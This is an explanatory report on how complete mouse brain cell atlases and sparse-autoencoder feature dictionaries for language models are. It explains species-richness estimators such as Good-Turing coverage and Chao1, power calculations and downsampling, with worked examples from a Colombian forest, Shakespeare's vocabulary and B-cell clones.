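# How complete are cell atlases and feature dictionaries? Coverage, missing kinds and unexplained variance

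## What a cell census and a feature dictionary are

A cell census samples the cells of a tissue to try to list every type and how common each one is. A feature dictionary is a list of the properties that an artificial neural network represents in its internal activity, such as a passage being in French or a sentence mentioning a dog. Neuroscientists take censuses to find out what a brain consists of. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how AI models work on the inside, build dictionaries for a similar reason. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its set of dictionaries as a microscope for its Gemma language models.

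Cell censuses and feature dictionaries are both lists built from samples, and nobody knows beforehand how long the full list is. A neuroscientist with 5,000 cell types, or an interpretability researcher with 50,000 features, still has to estimate how much the list leaves out. Ecologists have long faced the same problem when counting species. This report uses "kind" to mean any item on such a list, whether a cell type, a feature or a species.

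### From tissue to clusters

Nearly all the cells of a mouse carry the same genes, but they do not all use the same ones. A cell copies the genes it is using into RNA, so counting its RNA molecules for each gene gives a profile of its gene activity. Single-cell RNA sequencing produces one such profile per cell.

In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the whole adult mouse brain. They cut the brains of 317 mice into slices about a third of a millimetre thick and dissected known regions from the slices. They softened each piece with an enzyme and passed it through narrower and narrower pipettes until it separated into single cells. A machine then attached a barcode to each cell's RNA, so the team could sequence thousands of cells together and still trace every molecule back to its cell. This produced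 about 7 million profiles, a number equal to about 5% of the cells in one mouse brain.

Many of those profiles were unusable because they came from damaged cells or debris, or were "doublets", in which two cells shared a barcode. After several rounds of filtering, Yao and colleagues kept around 4.0 million.

An algorithm then sorted the profiles into clusters, groups of cells with similar gene activity. It divided the cells into broad groups, then kept dividing each group until the resulting groups no longer differed enough. For any two clusters to count as different, at least eight genes generally had to be active in many cells of one and in far fewer cells of the other. The final atlas has 5,322 clusters, which the team arranged into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes.

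A cluster is only a candidate for a cell type. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true types, and a different stopping rule would have given a different number of clusters.

A second atlas of the mouse brain appeared on the same day in December 2023. For *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) sequenced the RNA in cell nuclei instead of whole cells. A nucleus contains less RNA, but researchers can extract it from frozen tissue, and some neurons are hard to get out of a brain intact. The team dissected 92 locations from 55 mice and ended with 4,388,420 nuclei. Their algorithm also split groups repeatedly, and it stopped when it could no longer find at least three marker genes on each side of a split. They count 4,998 clusters. Readers may also see a count of 5,030, which differs by less than 1% and appears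 in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025), a comparison of the two atlases.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activation has a fixed length, which is fewer than 5,000 numbers in the three Gemma and Llama models that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

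One might hope that each number in the vector stood for one intelligible property. In language models it seldom does: a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked from a different picture, in which a feature is a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a weighted sum of such directions:

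$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength on the current token, which is zero if the feature is absent. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token, since most features represent things that are irrelevant to that token.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more if the angles may be slightly off. The superposition hypothesis is that neural networks use this extra room to represent more features than they have dimensions. The drawback is interference, because when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too. If features are rarely active, though, two overlapping ones are seldom active together, and interference does little harm.

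In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Feature A pushes a number up and feature B pushes it down. If they rarely occur on the same token, a positive value indicates A and a negative value indicates B, with errors only when both are present. Recovering the features this way requires a nonlinear decoder, because it must treat positive and negative values separately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as the two features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder can recover at most half of their combined variance.

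Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it kept more than two, with overlapping directions. The researchers said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, although most work on feature dictionaries assumes it.

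Superposition also makes it unclear how long a complete feature list would be, because it lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions. Without it, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could hold at most 4,000 features, and a researcher would know when to stop looking.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for building a feature dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It turns each activation into a short list of active dictionary entries and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, who trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, the two steps are

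$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line, the encoder, maps the activation $x$, with $n$ numbers, to a code $f(x)$ with $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero, which makes the code sparse. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction of length one in activation space. The second line, the decoder, adds up the directions whose entries in the code are not zero, each multiplied by its entry. The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$.

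Training adjusts them so as to make a loss as small as possible, on average over a large number of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. The second is the number of nonzero entries in the code multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so each nonzero entry adds $\lambda$ to the loss. This is the loss for one common design, the JumpReLU SAE, in which $\sigma$ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Early SAEs used the sum of the entries' sizes as the sparsity term instead of a count. TopK SAEs need no sparsity term because their $\sigma$ keeps only the $K$ largest entries.

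Reducing one of the two terms can increase the other. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), there are no biases, and $\lambda = 2$. Using both directions reconstructs the activation exactly, with a loss of 0 + 4 = 4. Using only the first gives (3, 0), with a squared error of 1 and a loss of 1 + 2 = 3. The worse reconstruction has the lower loss, so an SAE trained this way will leave out weak components even when its dictionary has a suitable entry for them.

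McDougall and colleagues call the dictionary entries "latents" and reserve "features" for whatever the model itself represents. The distinction is worth keeping, since a latent may or may not match a feature. Two numbers describe the size of an SAE. Its width is $M$, the number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs have widths from about 16,000 to a million and L0 values from about 10 to 150. The model card for one release, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most purposes. At a width of 64,000 and an L0 of 50, fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a typical token.

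Unlike in a cell census, researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE before training starts. In the mouse atlases, the clustering procedure determined the number of clusters, although the stopping rule influenced it. Shi and colleagues point out that the number of latents is a setting, separate from the unknown number of features in the model. A dictionary with a million latents is therefore no evidence that the model has a million features, or that it has only a million.

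SAEs depend on a sample, as censuses do. Alibaba Cloud reports training Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for seven of the Qwen language models, on half a billion tokens drawn from the models' own training data. The SAEs could not learn a latent for a property that never appeared in those tokens.

### Three questions about completeness

"How complete is it?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may be far apart.

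*What share of instances is covered?* In a census, an instance is a cell, and the share covered is the fraction of all cells in the tissue that belong to types the census has already found. Statisticians call this fraction sample coverage. In a dictionary, an instance is one occurrence of a feature on one token.

*What share of kinds has been found?* Here a type with a dozen cells counts as much as a type with a million.

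*What share of variance is explained?* This question applies mainly to dictionaries, because an SAE reconstructs each activation with a measurable error, while clustering labels cells without reconstructing their profiles. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations, and explained variance is one minus FVU. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), for example, uses this definition.

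The mouse atlases show how far instances and kinds can diverge. French and colleagues found that the ten largest clusters contain 28.9% of the cells in the whole-cell atlas and 52.4% of the nuclei in the other. Ten clusters out of roughly 5,000 are 0.2% of the list. Someone who had discovered only those ten could truthfully report having covered more than half of the sampled nuclei. (These are shares of the sample, not of the brain. Yao and colleagues, for instance, picked out most of their cells by a fluorescent label that marks neurons, so their sample has more neurons in it than a random one would.)

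A dictionary's shares of kinds found, instances covered and variance explained can all differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 features, which become active independently of one another and whose directions do not overlap. A hundred are common, each active on one token in 100, and the other 900 are rare, each active on one token in 100,000. An SAE has a latent for every common feature and reconstructs those features perfectly, but has no latents for the rare ones. It has found 10% of the kinds but covers 99% of the instances, because an average token has one common feature active and only 0.009 rare ones. If all features are equally strong when active, it also explains about 99% of the variance. If the rare features are instead three times as strong, the share of variance explained falls to about 92%, because variance grows with the square of strength. The shares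 of kinds and instances stay the same.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Interpretability researchers sometimes use "dark matter" for what a dictionary leaves out, but they mean two different things by it. In *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah of Anthropic used it for missing kinds of features, those so rare that no practicable SAE would pick them up, and suggested that these might be the vast majority of features. In October 2024, Engels and colleagues used it for unexplained variance, the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct.

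In this report, "missing features" are properties that the model represents but for which the dictionary has no latent. "Unexplained variance" is the share of the activations' variance that remains in the reconstruction error. Either can be large while the other is small. The invented dictionary above lacks 900 of 1,000 features, yet its first version leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained. For the activation (3, 1), the dictionary had a latent for the smaller component, but it stayed off, which caused an error even though no feature was missing.

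## Estimating how many kinds a sample has missed

Statisticians have had ways to estimate the number of missing kinds since the middle of the twentieth century. They developed these methods for animal species and words, but the methods apply to any sample in which each individual has a definite label. The inputs are the number of individuals in the sample, $n$, and the number of kinds that appear once, twice, three times and so on. Ecologists call kinds that appear exactly once singletons and kinds that appear exactly twice doubletons; $f_1$ is the number of singletons and $f_2$ the number of doubletons. The unknown is $f_0$, the number of kinds in the population but not in the sample. Richness, the total number of kinds, is the number observed plus $f_0$.

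Chao and Colwell (2017) explain in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* that the low counts are the most useful for estimating how many kinds a sample has missed. A common kind turns up many times in any decent sample, so its count is almost no help. A kind that turned up only once could easily have been missed, and if there are many of these, the sample probably missed others like them.

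### The chance that the next individual is new

Alan Turing found the central formula during the Second World War. He was working on German ciphers and needed the frequencies of rare code elements, including some that had not yet appeared in any intercepted message. His colleague I. J. Good later published the result with his permission. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, estimates sample coverage as

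$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The next individual drawn belongs to a new kind exactly when it is a singleton, the only one of its kind in the enlarged sample. Because the order of drawing makes no difference, this individual is as likely to be a singleton as any other. Its chance of being one is therefore the share of singletons in the enlarged sample, which is very close to the share in the current sample, $f_1/n$. The chance that the next individual belongs to a new kind is thus about $f_1/n$, and coverage is about $1 - f_1/n$.

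One of Good's examples is a sample of 43,989 words of American newspaper English. It contained 6,001 different words, 2,976 of which occurred only once, so coverage is about 93%. Good imagined a foreigner who learns all 6,001 words and still finds 6.7% of the words in a newspaper unfamiliar, or about one in 15. If the foreigner learned only the 3,025 words that occurred at least twice, 11.6% would be unfamiliar, so leaving out half the vocabulary lowers coverage by about five percentage points.

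### From coverage to a number of missing kinds

Coverage gives the combined share of all the unseen kinds, but not how many there are. The missing 7% of newspaper English could be a few thousand fairly rare words or a million extremely rare ones. Estimating the number of unseen kinds from their combined share requires some idea of how rare a typical one is.

Singletons provide one. The next individual drawn belongs to a kind that is now a singleton only if it ends up as one of a pair in the enlarged sample. Doubletons contain $2f_2$ individuals, so by the same reasoning as before the chance of this is about $2f_2/n$. Dividing by the number of singletons gives their average frequency in the population, $2f_2/(n f_1)$. Unseen kinds should on average be no commoner than that. Since their combined share is $f_1/n$, there must be at least this many of them:

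$$f_0 \;\ge\; \frac{f_1/n}{2f_2/(n f_1)} \;=\; \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The statistician Anne Chao published this bound in 1984, deriving it by a different route, and ecologists know it as Chao1. Other disciplines hardly used it for the first ten years. A later version corrects a bias and also avoids dividing by zero when there are no doubletons. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give it as

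$$\hat{S} = S_{obs} + \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

where $S_{obs}$ is the number of kinds observed.

Chao1 is close to the true richness when the unseen kinds are about as rare as the singletons, but too low when many of them are much rarer. Schmitz and Rahmann tested it and other estimators on simulated populations of 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species. Simple methods based on singletons did well on several populations, but tended to fall short when the species differed greatly in abundance and the sample was only 1% to 5% of the population.

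### A forest in Colombia

López-Vargas, Macías-Pinto and colleagues surveyed El Mangón, a 24-hectare forest in southwestern Colombia, for *Floristic Diversity, Structure and Carbon Storage of a Sub-Andean Forest* (2026). They laid out five strips, each 50 metres by 4, and recorded every tree and shrub with a stem more than about 1.6 centimetres thick. They counted 498 plants of 35 species. Twelve of the species had only one plant in the sample, and four had two.

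Coverage is 1 − 12/498, or 97.6%. Only about one plant in 42 should belong to a species the team had not found in the strips.

For richness, the bias-corrected formula gives

$$35 + \frac{12 \times 11}{2 \times 5} = 35 + 13.2 = 48.2$$

So the strips contain about 73% of the estimated species, and those species account for nearly all the plants. The other 27%, about 13 species, are so rare that together they make up only 2.4% of the plants, or about one plant in 550 per species on average.

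The coverage estimate is much more stable than the richness estimate. If the team had found a second plant of one of the twelve singletons, coverage would have risen by only 0.2 points, but the richness estimate would have dropped to 44. If they had missed one plant of a doubleton, the richness estimate would have risen to 54 or 55. The uncorrected formula gives 53, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 106 by the method Chao and Colwell describe. There could be more than 106 species, because the interval accounts only for chance variation in the counts.

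López-Vargas and colleagues also compiled a plant list for the whole forest over twelve expeditions. It includes 25 tree species and 31 shrub species, and the total of 56 is compatible with a lower bound of 48. This is a loose check because the list also covers the forest's edges, while the strips were all in the interior.

Ecologists often measure how complete an inventory is by the ratio of observed to estimated richness, here 73%. This ratio can mislead when samples are very small. A map square with two mammal records, both rabbits, has no singletons and would score 100%. For this reason, Escribano, Galicia and Ariño (2019), in *Completeness of Digital Accessible Knowledge (DAK) about terrestrial mammals*, required at least 25 records before calling any square of their map of Spain and Portugal well sampled. Only 620 of the 5,874 squares with data met that requirement and also reached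 a ratio of 0.7.

### Rarefaction curves

A rarefaction curve plots the expected number of kinds against sample size. Researchers calculate it from the sample they have, by working out how many kinds a random subset of each size would contain on average. They use it mainly to compare samples of different sizes. In El Mangón, the third strip had 18 species and the first had only 15, but the first also had the fewest plants, 52. A random 52 plants from the third strip would contain 13.5 species on average, so the first strip was richer for its size.

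A flat curve is evidence of high coverage, but many kinds may still be missing, so people who take it as a sign that further sampling is pointless may be wrong. The slope at the end of the curve is the expected number of new kinds per additional individual, which *On species richness and rarefaction* explains is one minus coverage. For the forest as a whole, the curve ends with a slope of 0.024 species per plant, which looks almost level on a graph, but Chao1 estimates that at least 13 species are missing.

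### How far ahead one can look

A researcher deciding whether to continue may care less about total richness than about how many new kinds the next batch will contain. Good and G. H. Toulmin answered this in 1956. Suppose each kind turns up at its own steady rate, and let $\lambda$ be the number of times it turns up on average in a sample of the present size. The chance that the present sample misses it is $e^{-\lambda}$. The chance that a further sample, $t$ times as large, then catches it is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the two, expanding the second as a series and adding up over all kinds gives terms that one can replace with observed counts:

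$$\hat{U}(t) = f_1 t - f_2 t^2 + f_3 t^3 - \dots$$

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) applied the formula to Shakespeare. His known works total 884,647 words and contain 31,534 different ones, counting "girl" and "girls" separately. Of these, 14,376 occur once and 4,343 twice. If someone discovered the same amount of new Shakespeare ($t = 1$), the formula predicts that it would contain 11,430 different words that are not in the known works, with a standard error of 178. This assumes that the new text resembles the old, and Efron and Thisted note that the prediction would fail if the discovery consisted entirely of business letters.

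Beyond $t = 1$ the formula breaks down because the powers of $t$ grow quickly. At $t = 10$ it multiplies the number of words that occur nine times by a billion, so a small chance variation in that count swamps the other terms. Damping the later terms helps, and one damped version predicts about 45,000 new words at $t = 10$, with a standard error of about 4,000, but it may also be biased. To find out how tightly the data constrain the answer, Efron and Thisted searched for the smallest and largest numbers of new words that were consistent with the counts to within about one standard error.

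| New text, as a multiple of the known works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

The range is narrow for a doubling of the text and wide when there is ten times as much new text as old ($t = 10$). Beyond that, the lower figure barely changes, while the upper one keeps rising. Efron and Thisted concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used, and that the counts contain very little information beyond $t = 10$.

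Newer methods have improved on the damped series but haven't changed this picture much. In Schmitz and Rahmann's comparison, the best of them accurately predicted the richness of samples up to ten times as large as the one observed. These methods require the size of the larger sample as an input, so they do not estimate the richness of a population of unknown size.

### Why there is no upper bound

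The "No limit" in the table would apply to any method, not just Efron and Thisted's, because the counts put no upper limit on the number of unseen kinds. Suppose Shakespeare had also known a million more words, each so rare that he would use it on average once in a million bodies of work the size of the one we have. Only about one of them would be likely to appear in the known works, so the counts would be almost the same even though his vocabulary would be larger by a million. The same argument works for a billion words, if they are rarer still. The counts can still give a lower bound, because the singletons and doubletons limit how few unseen kinds there can be.

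Goodman (1949), in *On the Estimation of the Number of Classes in a Population*, had already proved the related result that, without prior knowledge of the population, no estimator of the number of classes is unbiased (right on average).

Fitting a curve to the counts and extending it to kinds seen zero times does not reliably solve this problem. Efron and Thisted tried a model that Ronald Fisher had devised in the 1940s for collections of animals. It fitted Shakespeare's counts extremely well but implied that his vocabulary was infinite. A model can match every count in the sample and still be wrong about kinds too rare to affect those counts. Good reached a similar view using data from a light trap in England, which had caught 15,609 moths of 240 species, 35 of which appeared only once. He estimated with some confidence that the unseen species made up about 0.2% of the moths, but he called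 the total number of species "largely metaphysical" because one could observe it only within very wide limits.

An upper bound therefore has to come from an assumption. The safest is that kinds cannot outnumber individuals. At the density found in the strips, El Mangón has about 120,000 trees and shrubs, so it has at most that many species of them, a bound too high to be useful. A stronger assumption gives a tighter bound but is harder to defend. For example, *A majority of HIV persistence during antiretroviral therapy* estimates how many distinct viral sequences remain in treated patients. It takes its lower bound from Chao1 and its upper bound from a model of how common the sequences are.

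### Counting clones of immune cells

Immunologists use these methods to estimate how many clones of B cells a person has. B cells are the white blood cells that make antibodies, and a clone is a group of them descended from the same cell. Researchers can recognise a clone by the gene sequences of its receptors, which differ between clones. A blood sample contains a tiny part of a person's B cells and misses many of the clones.

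*Robust estimates of overall immune-repertoire diversity from high-throughput measurements on samples* (Kaplinsky and Arnaout, 2016) presents Recon, a method for estimating how many immune-cell clones a sample has missed. Recon searches for the mixture of clone sizes in the body that would be most likely to produce the counts in the sample. It starts with a model in which all clones are the same size, then adds sizes one at a time until another would only fit noise. On 3,200 simulated samples with experimental noise, its median error was 23%, compared with 53% for Chao's estimator.

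One healthy adult's sample had 61,000 B cells of a particular class, belonging to 2,759 clones. Recon estimated a total of 5,870 clones, with an interval from 4,761 to 8,395, so the sample contained an estimated 47% of them. This share varied a good deal between the six data sets. A sample of 8,000 memory B cells from a vaccinated adult contained 336 of an estimated 473 clones, or 71%. A sample of 26,000 plasma cells from bone marrow contained 14,337 of an estimated 37,110, or 39%.

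Kaplinsky and Arnaout also calculated an entropy-based measure of diversity, which weights each clone according to its size. They express it as the number of equally common clones that would be just as diverse. It was 696 in the sample of 61,000 cells and an estimated 700 in the whole body. Including the more than 3,000 missing clones changed it by less than 1%, because nearly all the weight is on large clones that were already in the sample.

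The estimate of 5,870 clones leaves out those too small to detect, which in this sample means clones of fewer than about 400 cells. Kaplinsky and Arnaout assumed that the body has 75 million B cells of this class, so a clone of 400 cells would contribute a third of a cell to the sample on average. If the smallest clones in their estimate are actually many single-cell clones, the total could be as high as 1 million, about 170 times the estimate. This upper bound exists only because the number of cells is finite and roughly known.

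### Why clones suit these estimators better than clusters

The same formulas are hard to apply to the mouse-brain atlases, where clusters would take the place of clones. The formulas depend on singletons, and a clustering algorithm produces hardly any clusters of just one cell.

A single cell is enough to reveal a clone. In four of Kaplinsky and Arnaout's data sets, receptor sequences counted as the same clone if they were at least 95% identical in one highly variable stretch, so a sequence that resembled no other counted as its own clone. But a single cell of an unknown brain type won't be recognized as a new type, because it cannot meet Yao and colleagues' eight-gene rule, which compares groups of cells. The algorithm will put the cell in the nearest cluster, or a quality filter will remove it as a damaged cell or a doublet.

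With $f_1 = 0$, the coverage formula gives 100% and Chao1 estimates no missing kinds, whatever the tissue contains. *How Many Genes Are Expressed in a Transcriptome?* (García-Ortega and Martínez, 2015) describes a common rule of thumb, to stop sampling once every kind has turned up at least twice. The rule is reasonable for genes, because a single RNA fragment can identify a gene, but it is worthless for clusters, because the algorithm guarantees that even a small, badly incomplete atlas satisfies it.

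In clone counts, a misread sequence can look like a new clone, which adds a false singleton and inflates the estimate. Kaplinsky and Arnaout also warn that the number of sequences from a clone is only a rough guide to its number of cells. Microbiologists have the same problem with misread sequences and often delete all singletons before analysis, which removes information the estimators need. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* partly corrects this by estimating the true number of singletons from the numbers of kinds seen two, three or four times. This works if the errors affect mainly the singletons. It doesn't work for clusters, because an algorithm that requires a group of cells before it recognises a type also removes the types seen two, three or four times. Atlas builders need methods that don't use those counts, such as power calculations,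 which give the number of cells needed to catch a type of a stated rarity, or comparisons between two overlapping lists.

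## How atlas builders decide that they have sampled enough cells

Clustering leaves no singletons to count, so atlas builders mostly judge their sample size in two other ways. One is a power calculation, which gives the chance of sampling enough cells of a type with an assumed frequency. The other is downsampling, in which they discard part of the data, cluster the rest again and check whether the same clusters reappear.

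### The power calculation

A power calculation assumes the number of rare types, $m$, the frequency of each, $p$, and the number of cells of each type that the researcher needs, $c$. One or two cells of a type aren't much use, so $c$ is usually between five and a hundred.

Suppose a researcher draws cells one at a time until $c$ of them belong to one particular type. The number of draws this takes, $T$, follows a negative binomial distribution:

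$$P(T = t) = \binom{t-1}{c-1}\, p^{c} (1-p)^{t-c}$$

The last draw has to be a cell of the type, while the other $c-1$ can fall anywhere among the earlier draws, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways they can do so. A sample of $n$ cells is big enough for this type if $T$ is no larger than $n$. If the types are independent of one another, the chance that the sample is big enough for all $m$ of them is

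$$P(T \le n)^m = \left[\,\sum_{t=c}^{n} \binom{t-1}{c-1}\, p^{c} (1-p)^{t-c}\right]^m$$

Hafemeister's widely used web calculator, *How many cells do we need to sample*, applies this formula. Its default example has ten rare types, each 2% of the tissue, and requires at least five cells of each. A sample of 250 cells would contain five of each on average, but any given type would fall short about half the time, and all ten would reach five in only about 0.3% of samples. For a 95% chance of getting at least five of every type, the researcher needs 619 cells, which would contain about 12 of each on average.

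The types are not quite independent, because a sample with more cells of one type has less room for the others. Davis, Gao and Navin (2019), in *SCOPIT*, wrote a program that takes this into account. If $N_i$ is the number of sampled cells of type $i$, it uses the multinomial distribution to calculate

$$P(N_1 \ge c,\; N_2 \ge c,\; \dots,\; N_m \ge c)$$

and finds the smallest sample for which this exceeds a chosen target. The correction turns out to be tiny. For ten types that each make up a tenth of the tissue, one of the cases they compare, the exact method requires 195 cells and the independent approximation 194. The choice of $p$ matters far more. Adding commoner types to the calculation makes almost no difference, so the answer depends nearly entirely on the frequency of the rarest types and how many of them there are.

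### Two atlases that used it

Rare cell types are hard to sample in the cerebellum because most of its neurons are granule cells. In *A transcriptomic atlas of mouse cerebellar cortex comprehensively defines cell types*, Kozareva, Martin and colleagues (2021) sequenced 780,553 nuclei from 16 parts of the mouse cerebellum, kept 611,034 and sorted them into 46 clusters. They assumed that there were at most ten very rare types, each making up 0.15% of the nuclei, and calculated the probability of sampling at least 70 nuclei of each. They report that it was above 90% and infer that they captured most of the variation in gene activity in the cerebellum.

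The 90% figure is too low for their data. By the formula above, roughly 60,000 nuclei would give a 90% chance of getting at least 70 from each of the ten types, and they had ten times as many. Each type would supply about 917 nuclei on average, so the chance is practically 100%. They could have made the original claim for types ten times rarer, at 0.015%.

Langlieb and colleagues had a smaller margin when they used SCOPIT for their atlas of the whole mouse brain. They assumed 19 rare types with 101 nuclei each out of 4,210,212 "mapped" nuclei, which gives each type a frequency of 0.0024%. The mapped nuclei, from a full set of 4,388,420, belonged to clusters that the team had also located in slices of brain tissue. They required 81 nuclei of each type, which is 80% of 101, and report "90% saturation of cell type discovery".

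The published 90% is the chance, calculated with SCOPIT, that a sample of a given size has at least 81 nuclei of every one of the 19 types. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of the brain's cell types that the atlas contains. The independent approximation gives about 71% for the mapped nuclei and 89%, close to the published figure, for the full set, which is only 4% larger. The result is this sensitive to sample size because the expected count (101, then 105) is not far above the required 81.

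The atlas contains types rarer than those this calculation treats as the rarest. Langlieb and colleagues mapped 1,937 of their 4,998 clusters. If those clusters account for all the mapped nuclei, the other 3,061 share the remaining 178,208, an average of about 58 each. The smallest cluster has 15 nuclei, according to French and colleagues. Many of the atlas's clusters therefore have fewer than the 81 nuclei that its saturation estimate uses as a standard.

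### Why the calculation is circular

Kozareva and colleagues based the 0.15% on the two rarest clusters they had found, and Langlieb and colleagues took their frequencies from the smallest of their mapped clusters. Saturation calculated this way hardly depends on the size of the atlas. A type with 101 nuclei in a sample of $n$ has an estimated frequency of $101/n$, so a second sample of $n$ nuclei would contain 101 of that type on average, whatever $n$ is. An atlas with only 42,000 nuclei would get the same 71% if its 19 rarest clusters also had 101 nuclei each, even though it would have missed many of the types in the larger atlas.

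SCOPIT's second mode, for use after an experiment, is circular by design. It treats the frequencies of the cell types as uncertain, but it assumes that the types already seen account for all the cells. Davis and colleagues tried it on a breast tumour in which an earlier team had found two populations by sequencing 84 cells. They calculated that 19 cells would have been enough for a 95% chance of detecting both. This is useful to someone who wants to repeat the experiment and find the same two populations, but it is not evidence against a third. Davis and colleagues say that their calculation does not estimate the number of undiscovered populations, and they refer readers to the ecologists' methods for that.

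The power calculation also applies to undescribed types, because a sample is as likely to catch an unknown type as a known one of the same frequency. If the cerebellum had an undescribed type at 0.15%, the atlas would almost certainly contain hundreds of its nuclei, provided that they survived the preparation and that the clustering algorithm could distinguish them from other types. A large sample is therefore good evidence against missing types above some frequency, but no evidence against rarer ones.

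A sample of 46,667 cells would contain an average of 70 cells of a type that makes up 0.15% of the population. For a type at 0.001%, or one cell in 100,000, the average would be about half a cell, and 63% of such samples would miss the type altogether. All 611,034 nuclei of the cerebellum atlas would contain about six, so the team would probably have sequenced this type without being able to recognise it.

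One remedy is to choose the lowest cell-type frequency to detect before looking at the data. *The Human Cell Atlas White Paper* (2018), the plan for an international project to map the cells of the human body, recommends sampling each tissue down to a predefined rarity. Researchers still have to start with an "educated guess" at the number of cell types, then revise it after a first round of sequencing and recalculate how many cells they need. They can then claim that the atlas is complete down to types that make up, say, one cell in 10,000, and readers can decide whether that is rare enough for their purposes.

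In small brains, atlas builders can judge whether they have sampled enough cells by comparing their sample with the total number of neurons. *A high-resolution atlas of the brain predicts lineage and birth order* describes 329,466 central-brain neurons pooled from many fruit flies. This is 9.8 times the number in a single fly, which implies about 33,600 neurons per central brain. A type found in every fly must have at least one neuron per brain, so even a type with only one should appear about ten times if the sampling was even. This argument doesn't depend on which types anyone has already found.

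Mouse atlases fall far short of this depth. If a mouse brain has about 140 million cells, the 4.4 million nuclei that Langlieb and colleagues sequenced equal about 3% of that number. At that rate, a type with 500 cells in the whole brain would contribute about 16 nuclei, just above the minimum of 15 that the nucleus atlas required for a cluster.

### Downsampling

Downsampling does not require researchers to assume how common each cell type is. If a researcher can discard half the cells and still find the same clusters, the discarded half apparently added little, and it seems reasonable to infer that sequencing more cells would add little too.

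Bhaduri, Nowakowski and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of cell types in a mouse brain single-cell atlas*, tried this on 1.3 million cells from the brains of mouse embryos shortly before birth. The company 10x Genomics had sequenced the cells and made the data public. About 1.22 million cells passed the team's quality checks. The team drew nine random sets of 101,592 cells, halved each one repeatedly, down to about 6,000 cells, and clustered every subset separately.

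To compare the results, they devised a measure called cluster preservation. For each original cluster, it is the largest share of the cells still in the subset that end up together in one new cluster. If 70 out of 100 such cells end up in one new cluster and the rest are scattered, preservation is 0.70. Preservation rose with the number of cells in the subset up to about 25,000 and then levelled off near 0.70.

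Broad types were much more stable than individual clusters. Cells often moved between clusters, but usually to one of the same general type. Bhaduri and colleagues concluded that 50,000 randomly chosen cells are enough to recover most of the biologically interpretable types in the data, but that populations below 1% might require far more. In a second data set, from many mouse organs, the clusters remained stable even with around 7,000 cells, probably because organs differ so much that a few cells are enough to distinguish them.

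They also closely examined one rare type, Cajal–Retzius cells, which help to organise the layers of the developing brain. The full data set had 20,550 of them, or 1.7%. Clustering these cells alone produced 18 groups. Some groups matched a known difference, such as the brain region where the cells originate. One gene that marks this origin no longer distinguished any group in subsets with fewer than about 800 Cajal–Retzius cells. Nine groups had no clear markers. Some seemed to reflect the condition of the cells, with unusually high or low levels of mitochondrial RNA, a common sign of cell quality.

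Cajal–Retzius cells had not reached saturation by the team's measures, because preservation was still rising with the number of cells. It isn't clear whether additional cells would have revealed real subtypes or given the algorithm more noise to divide.

### What a plateau can mean

Preservation stopped rising at 0.70 as the subsets grew, whichever subset Bhaduri and colleagues used as the reference. It should have approached 1 if the types were sharply distinct and the two clusterings differed only because of random sampling. Bhaduri and colleagues infer that about 30% of cells have no stable cluster. Where gene activity changes gradually from one group of cells to the next, an algorithm has to draw a boundary somewhere. A slightly different sample can shift that boundary, and sampling more cells of the same kind will not prevent this.

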